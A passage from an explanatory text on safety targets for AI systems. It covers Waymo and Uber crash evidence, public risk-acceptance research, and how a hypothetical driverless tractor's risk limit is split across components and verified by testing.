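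Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 9 property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 or so expected of human drivers over the same distance, and 2 bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the expected 26 or so. They also did much better than newer human-driven cars with modern safety equipment, so the age of ordinary cars does not explain the result. Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which someone blames the insured driver, so this is the closest available evidence on the Law Commissions' fault-accident standard. However, Waymo supplied the data on its own cars and helped to write the study.

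Neither study compares Waymo with a careful and competent driver, because no database records crashes for such people separately. If careful drivers had a rate of 0.7, the figure invented for the earlier example, Waymo would pass easily at 0.15 and narrowly at 0.61, the unfavourable end of the interval. Waymo has also compared its software with a computer model of an ideal human who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulations of 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Arizona, the ideal human avoided 10 of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12. This is the right kind of comparison for the British standard, but a difference of two simulated crashes is weak evidence.

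It is also uncertain how far American results apply to Britain. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly's transport committee, made up of elected members, remains unconvinced that they apply to London's complex streets. The committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there and questioned the operators' safety claims. It also heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, which crash statistics miss unless somebody gets hurt.

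The difference between American and British benchmarks may matter more than the difference in street layout. About two and a half times as many people die per mile on American roads as on British ones. If the same ratio applied to serious injuries and Waymo's cars kept their American crash rate, an 85% reduction against American drivers would become a reduction of about 60% against British ones. At the unfavourable end of the interval, the cars would be about 1.6 times as dangerous as the average British driver. The real result would probably be better, since the cars would also benefit from whatever makes British roads safer. Still, the calculation shows why the draft's tenth principle requires comparable places. Waymo's record is good evidence that an automated car can be safer than the average driver, but much weaker evidence that a particular car will meet the British standard in London.

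### Comparisons with clinicians

Medical researchers also compare AI with the people who do the work, but they can often run a controlled trial. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. In interim results from 2023, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the other group. The rate of false alarms was the same, and radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI support. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, which Waymo's researchers could only approximate by adjusting their benchmark.

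Many medical trials test whether a new method is "non-inferior", meaning worse by no more than a set margin. Researchers choose the margin before they see the data, and that choice is a decision about acceptable risk. Other trials use a fixed threshold instead of a comparison with clinicians. In the trial that the US Food and Drug Administration considered for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, the system had to detect at least 85% of the patients who had the disease, and it detected 87%.

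Researchers can also include as many diseased eyes in a test set as they can find, whereas a road trial has to wait for crashes. This is much of the reason why medical regulators can use a numerical standard when the British transport ministry felt that it could not. Comparison with clinicians raises a problem similar to that of the average driver, because a system that beats a tired general radiologist may still do worse than a specialist. The fair benchmark depends on who would otherwise have read the scan.

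## What level of risk the public accepts

A car that drives as well as a careful person may still seem too dangerous to the people who share the road with it. Researchers can find out how much risk people accept either by studying the risks people already run or by asking them.

### Risks people already run

In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (*Science*, 1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr inferred acceptable risk from existing behaviour. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident statistics show how much risk people accept. Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with the activities' monetary benefits. People seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. The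 accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

Comparing a new risk with the risks people already run has a weakness, because it assumes that people accept those risks. HSE points out that somebody who refuses to travel by car or plane may have far fewer chances of a job or promotion. People may also be unaware of a risk. If villagers keep using a footpath near a tractor without knowing that it has no driver, this doesn't show that they accept the risk. HSE's own limits have the same weakness, since they are based partly on such comparisons.

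### Asking people directly

For "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power. The respondents rated the risks and benefits of each, then said how much safer it would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could get and still be acceptable. They also rated each risk on qualities such as how new it was, how much people dreaded it and whether they could control it.

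Respondents thought the current risk of many of the activities was too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption. In later studies, the group found that most of the qualities combined into two factors: dread, which includes lack of control and the potential for catastrophe, and unfamiliarity, which includes newness and effects people can't see. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted regulators to reduce it. The sample of 76 was small and unrepresentative, but similar patterns appeared in larger samples.

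HSE draws on this research and lists four particularly important influences: how well people understand the process, how fairly it distributes the danger, how much control they have, and whether they chose the risk. The tractor does badly on all four, because walkers don't know how the detector works, bear the danger while the farmer gets the benefit, can't control the machine, and didn't choose the risk.

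Aversion can also enter the cost calculation, because HSE considers a higher value for preventing a death appropriate where people appear highly averse to the risk. If the maker doubled the value for driverless machines, the £2,000 thermal camera on the improved tractor would be worth £452 in prevented deaths over ten years instead of £226. The camera would still cost more than four times its safety benefit, so doubling the value would not change the decision.

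### Surveys about self-driving cars

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people without asking them outright how many times safer the cars should be. Some respondents judged self-driving cars and others judged human-driven ones. All of them saw scenarios with different frequencies of traffic deaths and said whether they would accept them. For each type of car, the researchers fitted a line of the form

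share who accept = a − b × log(risk)

and compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than that of existing traffic. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers themselves called the result inconclusive because it came from a single survey. It also dates from before most people could have ridden in a driverless taxi.

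The factor of five can still serve as a rough check on the tractor maker's limit. In the earlier comparison, 1,000 ordinary tractors struck 2 walkers a year. Driverless tractors five times as safe would strike 0.4, and tractors a hundred times as safe would strike 0.02. The present design strikes about 10. The maker's chosen limit of one death in 10 million encounters allows

1,000 tractors × 100 encounters × 0.0000001 = 0.01 deaths a year,

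which is stricter than both. The maker therefore doesn't need to tighten its limit on the strength of this survey, although it does need a much better tractor.

People demand so much safety from self-driving cars partly because they overrate their own driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants in total. Participants demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, and the safer they believed their own driving to be, the more they demanded. Someone who believes they have 0.5 crashes per million miles will see an automated car with a rate of 0.8 as more dangerous than driving themselves, even if the average driver's rate is 1.0. Some people really are that safe, but those who think so can't all be right. The researchers found these biases hard to overcome and suggested that promoters of self-driving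 cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

British results suggest the opposite on that last question. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a December 2024 survey by the consultancy DG Cities of a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Only 3.7% would use an automated car slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver, compared with 36.8% for an equally safe car, 56.5% for a slightly safer one and about 75% for a much safer one. Yet only 37% put road safety among their top two priorities for transport, and 92% underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on British roads. The average guess was 11,402, while the official figure for 2023 was 29,711.

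In further DG Cities research, reported by TransportXtra, support for widespread use of automated cars rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the cars would cut deaths and serious injuries by 5%. This question differs from the one that produced the demand for cars five times as safe, so the results don't necessarily conflict. If automated cars did a tenth of all driving, they would have to halve the casualties on their share of the miles to cut the national total by 5%, but if they did all the driving, they would need to be only 5% safer. Respondents probably didn't do this calculation, so a regulator can't derive a required crash rate from their answers.

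The purpose of the research also matters. DG Cities' *Is it possible to shift public opinion on automated cars?* says the research was part of a government-funded project to help bring self-driving vehicles to market. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) observes that researchers mostly measure how dangerous people find automated cars and seldom how dangerous they find the human drivers around them. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than drivers did.

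### What people say after discussion

Surveys mostly capture first reactions. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (June 2026), DG Cities and two other firms gave people time to learn about the issues and debate them. They held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants discussed casualty figures and road incidents and could question an expert.

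The share of participants who considered the "careful and competent" driver a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Much of this change came from people who had been uncertain, a group that shrank from 44.8% to 16.7%. Casualty figures mostly reinforced what people already believed. A graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving did help, because most participants found the average unacceptable as a standard.

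The 72.6% is harder to interpret because participants understood "careful and competent" differently. One thought half of all drivers met that description, while another wanted the benchmark to beat the top 5%. The researchers recommended defining "careful and competent" as the standard of "the very best drivers". But British courts already hold every human driver to the careful and competent standard, so it can hardly describe only the best. The participants may therefore have approved a stricter standard than the one in the Act. They also judged incidents harshly, usually deciding that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them.

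Participants cared how safe the vehicles were and who checked them. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose casualty and collision data from real use, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They didn't want manufacturers to set the standard or assess themselves. The sample was not representative, so these numbers can't be used to estimate what share of the British public agrees.

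Experts have such doubts too. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, of 231 aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it. They rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for eight hypothetical uses of AI from 1 to 7. The average was 4.4, and two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. The highest-scoring use, at 4.88, was allocating airport terminals to airlines, which has no direct link to safety. The lowest-scoring use was a system that would take over air traffic controllers' work. Respondents were sure that controllers would lose their skills and be unable to step in if it failed.

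EASA collected these answers in January 2024, largely through its own AI community, so they reflect what an interested group thought at the time. They can't be converted into a tolerable accident rate, because nobody was asked about one. They are useful for the reasons respondents gave, such as the loss of controllers' skills, a hazard that belongs in a risk assessment however comfortable people feel.

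### Why surveys, purchases and reactions to accidents disagree

Unlike customers, who have to weigh safety against price and convenience, survey respondents can demand a much safer car without paying more or waiting longer for it. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 61% of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and only 13% would trust one. That spring, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. The figures are compatible because Waymo's passengers lived in a few cities and had chosen to ride, while most people in the survey had never had the chance. Participants in the British workshops expected to want less proof once the vehicles were familiar, as they do with aircraft.

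Purchases also don't show whether the risk is acceptable to people who bear it without buying the product. If every farmer in the county bought the tractor, that would show that farmers accept the risk, but walkers would have had no part in the decision.

Accidents can also change how much risk the public accepts. HSE describes a theory called the social amplification of risk, in which concern grows or shrinks as it spreads from the first victims. After an airline crash, for example, heavy coverage, disagreement among experts and dramatic images can all increase concern. Cruise lost its Californian permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the death of a cat led to calls for local votes on Waymo. Neither event changed the estimated crash rate much. A strong reaction can still be rational, because one accident can expose a fault that every car in the fleet shares, or show that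 the company doesn't tell the truth about its cars.

### Four deaths at Lyme Bay

In March 1993, four teenagers from an activity centre died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Ministers asked for new rules, and the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, consulted on licensing companies that sold such activities to young people. The Commission acknowledged in its consultation document that the historic risk of death was low, and that the government normally reserved licensing for work such as storing explosives or running nuclear plants. The public still wanted licences, and the scheme began in April 1996. HSE says this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that offer young people challenging activities.

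The scheme's scope reflects this expectation more than danger, since cold water is the same hazard whether or not a licence is required. According to HSE's *The adventure activities licensing scheme legislation*, a company needs a licence to take paying under-18s canoeing on the sea, but a Scout group taking its own members does not, and a company does not need one if a parent accompanies each child.

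HSE later announced that the licensing authority would be abolished and replaced by a code of practice. It considered the activities low risk because the sector had a good safety record and there had been no prosecutions under the 2004 regulations. But that record could mean either that licensing worked or that it was never necessary. The authority survived, and in 2024 HSE's *Adventure activities licensing proposed changes* asked only about adjusting the length of licences and how applications are assessed. The scheme was still in force in May 2026. The public concern of 1993 has therefore shaped the rules for thirty years, although HSE twice described the risk as low.

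### Public demand or expected harm

Critics of this kind of regulation argue that the regulator should set priorities by expected harm, because money spent on a small but frightening risk can't be spent on a larger, duller one, and people die as a result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for cost-benefit analysis partly to correct for public fears that are out of proportion to the facts. The British surveys partly support him, because people who don't know how many casualties human drivers cause can't judge how much harm a delay to safer cars would do. HSE itself warns against "regulating slavishly" under pressure, because a concern may pass while the rules and their costs remain.

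Slovic and others reply that a count of deaths is not a neutral measure of risk, because whoever does the counting has already decided which harms matter and whether it matters who suffers them. Walkers can understand the statistics and still object to driverless tractors that harm fewer people in total but strike more walkers. Fear of new technology can also be sensible when the experts' estimate of the risk is uncertain. A public that loses trust in the regulator may reject a technology that would have saved lives.

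The disagreement shrinks if the regulator separates factual beliefs from value judgements. If people believe that British roads injure 11,402 people a year, they are wrong, and the regulator should correct the error rather than write it into a rule. But elected politicians are entitled to act on the judgement that children deserve more protection than adults who choose a dangerous sport. The hard cases mix the two. Someone who asks for a car five times as safe may overrate their own driving, reasonably distrust the maker's figures, or believe that companies should meet a higher standard than individuals. Independent certification would address the distrust without changing the limit.

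HSE takes a middle position, using risk assessments to inform decisions rather than dictate them. When public perception and its own analysis diverge, it sometimes publishes a discussion document. If people still disagree because of deeply held beliefs, the Commission or ministers decide. This seems the right way to divide responsibility, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever decides which concerns will last.

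### What a maker can do

The tractor's maker can't run a national inquiry, but it can talk to the people its machine puts at risk, including regular walkers, parents, dog owners, people who are unsteady on their feet, the farmer and the neighbour who owns the sheep. The people most exposed may be the hardest to reach. Rural non-drivers were the hardest group to recruit for the British workshops, and the journey to Norwich put some of them off, so the maker should hold its meetings in the village.

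The best time to consult the public is before the maker fixes its risk limit, while the design can still change. Someone independent should run the meeting because people have little trust in manufacturers. Participants need to hear who bears the risk, how large it is and what remains uncertain, including that the present design misses people lying in the grass. They should answer the same questions before and after the discussion. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, a British government exercise from 2018, brought over 150 people to three workshops each. Two or three evenings in a few villages would be more proportionate for one model of tractor. A group that small can reveal concerns the engineers have missed, but the maker would need a representative survey to learn how common those concerns are.

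The record should state who took part, what they were told, how their answers changed and what the maker did about each concern. For the tractor, part of it might look like this:

| Concern | What it rests on | Maker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The tractor won't notice someone who has fallen | A fact, confirmed by the maker's own analysis | Add a scanner at ankle height |
| Nobody told walkers that it has no driver | A judgement about consent | Put mowing times and a warning at both stiles |
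| Dogs run ahead through long grass | A factual claim that the maker has not tested | Add dogs in long grass to the detector's tests |
| There should always be a driver on board | A judgement about control | Reject, because the driver could die in a rollover; record the objection |

Warnings at the stiles don't amount to consent, so the maker can't use them to justify a looser limit. The maker should also keep a record of the objections it rejected, so that an assessor can see that not all the walkers agreed. After the first mowing season, or sooner if the tractor hits anyone, the maker should go back to the village and ask again.

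## Passing the risk limit down to the AI component

The tractor's maker has set its limit at one death in 10 million encounters with a walker, but the engineers who train the detector can't use that figure directly, because they can measure how often the detector misses a person but not how often the tractor would kill one. The maker therefore has to work out what can go wrong, decide which parts of the machine should prevent it, and give each part a share of the permitted risk. ISO/IEC TR 5469 likewise derives failure targets for AI from the goals for the whole system, and notes that a system needs the same level of safety whether or not it contains AI.

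### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In one common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each function. The detector's function is to mark people and animals, so its analysis might begin like this:

| Guide word | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The detector never marks a walker | Only the stop device can prevent a strike |
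| Late | It marks a walker at three metres | The tractor brakes too late |
| Other than | It labels a crouching child as a sheep | The tractor slows instead of stopping |
| Intermittent | It marks a walker in one picture and loses them in the next | The software can't work out where the walker is going |
| More | It marks a thistle as a person | The farmer gets tired of needless stops and lowers the sensitivity |

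Engineers can then connect these errors in a fault tree, which starts from the harm and works down through its causes. They multiply probabilities where several failures must all occur, and add them (if they are small) where any one is enough. The tractor strikes a walker only if the detector misses the person and the stop device fails, so engineers multiply those two probabilities. The stop device fails if its scanner, relay or brakes fail, so they add those three probabilities.

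The search also has to be complete. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their argument templates for autonomous systems with ML components, treat completeness as a claim that needs its own support. Nobody can prove that a search is complete. The tractor's maker, for example, had not tested for dogs in long grass until villagers mentioned them.

The analysis must also define what counts as a miss. Near the footpath, the redesigned tractor moves at 4 km/h and takes about 12 seconds to close from 20 metres to the six metres at which the stop device reacts. At ten pictures a second, the detector has about 120 chances to spot the walker. If the errors were independent, a detector that missed the walker in nine pictures out of ten would miss all 120 only about once in 300,000 encounters. But successive pictures are almost identical, so a detector that fails to recognise a crouching child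 in one will probably fail in the next. The maker should therefore count misses per encounter rather than per picture.

### Splitting the risk budget

Earlier estimates treated every strike as fatal. At 4 km/h, many people whom both protections miss will step aside or escape with injuries, and the maker now estimates that one in ten of them will be killed. The highest tolerable rate of joint misses is then

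0.0000001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million encounters.

The stop device now has a second scanner at ankle height, and the maker expects it to fail once in 1,000 times. If its failures are independent of the detector's, the detector may miss

0.000001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.001, or 1 person in 1,000.

The present detector already achieves this. The maker could also meet the same limit with a stop device that fails once in 10,000 times and a detector that misses one person in 100. Relying mostly on the stop device makes sense because failure records exist for scanners and relays. The calculation allots the whole limit to missed people. If the blades could also throw stones at walkers, the maker would first have to set aside part of the limit for that risk.

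Aviation regulators split a larger risk budget in a similar way. They estimated from past records that about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. They therefore allowed all systems together one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 potential failure conditions that could destroy it, so each may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

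### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level limits the probability of failure per demand for functions needed no more than once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
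| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

With 100 encounters a year and a detector that misses one person in 1,000, the tractor needs its stop device about once in ten years, so the limit per demand applies. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, so a cautious maker would aim for SIL 3. The failure rates of the device's parts must add up to no more than the rate allowed for the whole device. For example, the scanners might fail 4 times in 10,000 demands, the relay 2 times and the brakes 4 times. Schneider Electric, which sells industrial control equipment, describes the same addition for hourly rates.

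The detector has to work in all 100 encounters each year, so the hourly limit applies to it. If the tractor mows for 500 hours a year, missing one person in 1,000 means 0.0002 dangerous failures an hour, which is twenty times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. The tractor can still meet its overall limit because the stop device works for most of the people the detector misses.

In ISO 26262, ratings for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3) determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) without a numerical risk limit. A higher number is worse on each scale, and adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

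If engineers rated a missed walker this way, severity would be S3 because the walker could die, and controllability would be C3 because someone lying in the grass can do nothing to avoid the harm. ISO 26262 lets engineers judge exposure by duration or by frequency, and here the two give different ratings. Encounters take up less than 1% of the tractor's working time, which suggests E2 and ASIL B, but they happen more than once a month, which suggests E3 and ASIL C. The farm-machinery standard ISO 25119 combines the same three factors, so the tractor's maker has to make a similar judgement. These schemes are quicker than a calculation from a risk limit, but the committees that drew up their tables have in effect already decided how much risk is tolerable.

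### Why a neural network can't simply have a SIL

A SIL consists of a target for random hardware failures and a set of methods for avoiding systematic faults. The hardware target has little to do with a neural network's misses. Even on a computer certified to SIL 3, the detector would miss the same child every time it received the same picture.

The methods for avoiding systematic faults start from a specification, which the detector lacks. ISO/IEC point out that conventional protective sensors do have one, because the standards for those sensors define detection by measurements, such as how many samples must return a value within a given tolerance.

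The detector's measured miss rate is not enough to assign it a SIL. The rate holds only for the mix of people, weather and vegetation in the test, and even a rate that matched a SIL would not replace the missing methods. Aviation regulators recognise a similar limit for ordinary software. They assign it a design assurance level, from A to E, instead of a failure probability. The level determines how rigorously developers must work.

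The next edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI more directly. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft applies to AI that developers can build and review with existing safety standards. For AI that needs further methods, it applies only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in development. A detector could not obtain a SIL from IEC 61508 alone.

### Usage levels and technology classes

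TR 5469 classifies AI by what it does in the system and by how well existing methods apply to it. This table illustrates its six usage levels with examples for the tractor.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the tractor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | The detector, whose marks trigger braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses a dirty scanner lens |
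| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the braking rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A tool that helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner that avoids the footpath at busy times |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that estimates the hay yield |

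The budget determines the detector's level. If the stop device could meet the whole risk limit alone, the detector would only reduce how often the tractor needed the stop device, and level C might be appropriate. But the maker relies on the detector to catch at least 999 people in 1,000, so the detector belongs at A1. Level D is the only level at which ISO/IEC allow AI to keep learning in service.

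The report divides technology into three classes according to the methods available for building and reviewing it. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A single detector can span several classes, because the code libraries that run it may be Class I while the learned model is Class II or III.

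Class II technology needs extra requirements at every level except D, and ISO/IEC know of no adequate set of methods for Class III. This is sensible, but it helps the tractor's maker less than it seems to, because the detector is Class II only if the maker can identify methods that reduce its risk enough. The maker wanted to find those methods in the standard.

### Hazards without a fault

A detector can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when the camera, computer and software all work as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers applying the standard look for limitations in what a system can do and for the conditions that turn them into hazards. They classify driving situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. They improve the design or restrict its use to deal with known hazardous situations, and test widely to find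 unknown ones.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares how standards cover known weaknesses of neural networks. It finds that ISO 26262 covers none of them, while ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 all cover poor generalisation, meaning errors on inputs unlike the training data.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers use it to turn requirements on the vehicle into requirements on the model and its data. For the tractor, for example, a limit on missed crouching children would lead to a requirement that the training and test sets contain enough pictures of crouching children. Wolny and colleagues describe the safety case as the main deliverable under ISO/PAS 8800, so a maker can't satisfy the document with just a list of completed tests.

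### Three architectures

With AI inside its safety function, a machine can do things that conventional devices can't, such as tell a child from a thistle at 20 metres, but the maker then has to show that the AI itself is reliable enough. Several networks can vote on each picture, but networks trained on the same pictures will probably miss the same people. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) suggests varying the teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. A monitor can also check for unfamiliar inputs or low confidence, although ISO/IEC warn that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

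Under the supervised arrangement, AI controls the machine and a conventional safety function can override it. The maker can give that function a safety integrity level (SIL), so the AI doesn't have to be nearly perfect. But this only works if a simple device can recognise the danger early enough. A scanner with a range of six metres works for a tractor at walking pace, but a car at 40 mph needs roughly 24 metres just to brake. ISO/IEC also note that tight limits can make the AI behave much like the device that limits it, so it adds little.

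AI in an advisory role gives information to people who make the decisions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents such a system for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts where the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A separate conventional shutdown system closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the AI predicts.

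Flehmig and colleagues place their AI at level D. But they want its forecasts to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns. That would change how often the safety function is needed, which TR 5469 gives as an example of level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could also lead operators to wait, leaving the shutdown system as the only protection. The AI and the shutdown system may share sensors, so a sensor that reads too low could cause errors in both.

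An advisory detector would be of little use on the tractor because nobody is on board, and a farmer who received an alert in the house would probably react too late.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was at the wheel. The NTSB's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

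The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Uber's design also didn't account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second because of concerns about false alarms. By then, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

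The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. If the results are accurate, this back-up would prevent 85% of such collisions, and removing it would make them almost seven times as frequent.

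That left the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had "removed a layer of safety redundancy".

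The operator was a weak back-up partly because people pay less attention to automation when they seldom have to intervene. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Multiplying the system's failure rate by an alert driver's would therefore have underestimated the risk.

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The conflict between Uber's radar and Volvo's braking system was a real problem, but Uber could have solved it before testing on public roads.

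### When both protections fail together

The tractor's protections are not fully independent either. Tall crops beside the footpath can make both the camera and the ankle-height scanner miss a walker, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The crops can block the camera's view, and the scanner's software, which has to ignore plant stems, may also ignore a leg among them.

Suppose one encounter in 50 happens beside tall crops, but half of the detector's misses occur there. The stop device fails in one in 50 of those encounters and in about 6 in 10,000 elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, so testing it separately would reveal nothing unusual. But when the detector has already missed someone, the stop device fails with a probability of

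0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.01, or 1 in 100.

The detector may then miss only

0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 person in 10,000.

The present detector misses ten times as many people as the limit allows. For duplicated hardware, engineers often assume that 1% to 10% of failures affect both units. If the stop device failed in 10% of the cases where the detector missed someone, the detector would have to miss no more than one person in 100,000. According to IEC, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures.

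Lowering the detector's average miss rate may not reduce joint failures much. Eliminating every miss in the open field would halve the miss rate but cut joint failures by only about 3%, because nearly all of them happen beside the crops. The maker therefore needs a separate requirement for encounters there. The detector may miss at most 1 person in 10,000 overall and 1 in 400 beside tall crops, where it now misses 1 in 40. The maker could also require the farmer to cut the crops back from the path, which might be cheaper than reducing the detector's miss rate there tenfold.

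## Evidence from testing: how much is enough

The tractor's maker now has a measurable requirement. The detector may miss at most 1 person in 10,000 overall and at most 1 in 400 beside tall crops. To test this, the maker can disconnect the blades, put an operator on board with a foot on the brake, send actors across the tractor's path and record whether the detector detects each one in time. Before starting, the maker has to work out how many of these encounters it needs.

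### The sample-size formula

If a detector misses a fraction p of the people it encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 gets through 100 encounters without a miss about 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence of anything better. It gets through 3,000 only about 5% of the time. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the maker can therefore reject a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse with 95% confidence. For any confidence C, it needs

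n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

which at 95% confidence comes to about 3 ÷ p. The table also shows how many encounters the maker needs if the detector misses somebody during the test. The last column assumes five minutes per encounter.

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters, no misses | Encounters, one miss | Encounters, two misses | Time with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 1,900 | 2,500 | 100 hours |
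| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 250,000 hours |

One team could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in a little over a year of full-time work, but ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take the same team about 120 years.

Allowing a single miss raises the number of encounters needed by 58%, and the maker has to decide in advance how many misses it will allow. Suppose it plans to test 3,000 encounters and allow no misses, but sees one and extends the test to 4,700. Under this procedure, a detector that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the maker retrains the detector to fix the miss, it has a new detector and must start the count again.

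The test also often fails detectors that meet the requirement. A detector that misses people at exactly the permitted rate fails 19 times out of 20, and one with a tenth of that miss rate still fails about a quarter of the time. A detector therefore needs a miss rate well below the permitted one to have a reasonable chance of passing.

The 95% means that a detector that doesn't meet the requirement would fail the test at least 95% of the time. A detector that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

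### Targets too strict to test

No realistic test is long enough to verify the strictest reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would average about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy and about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

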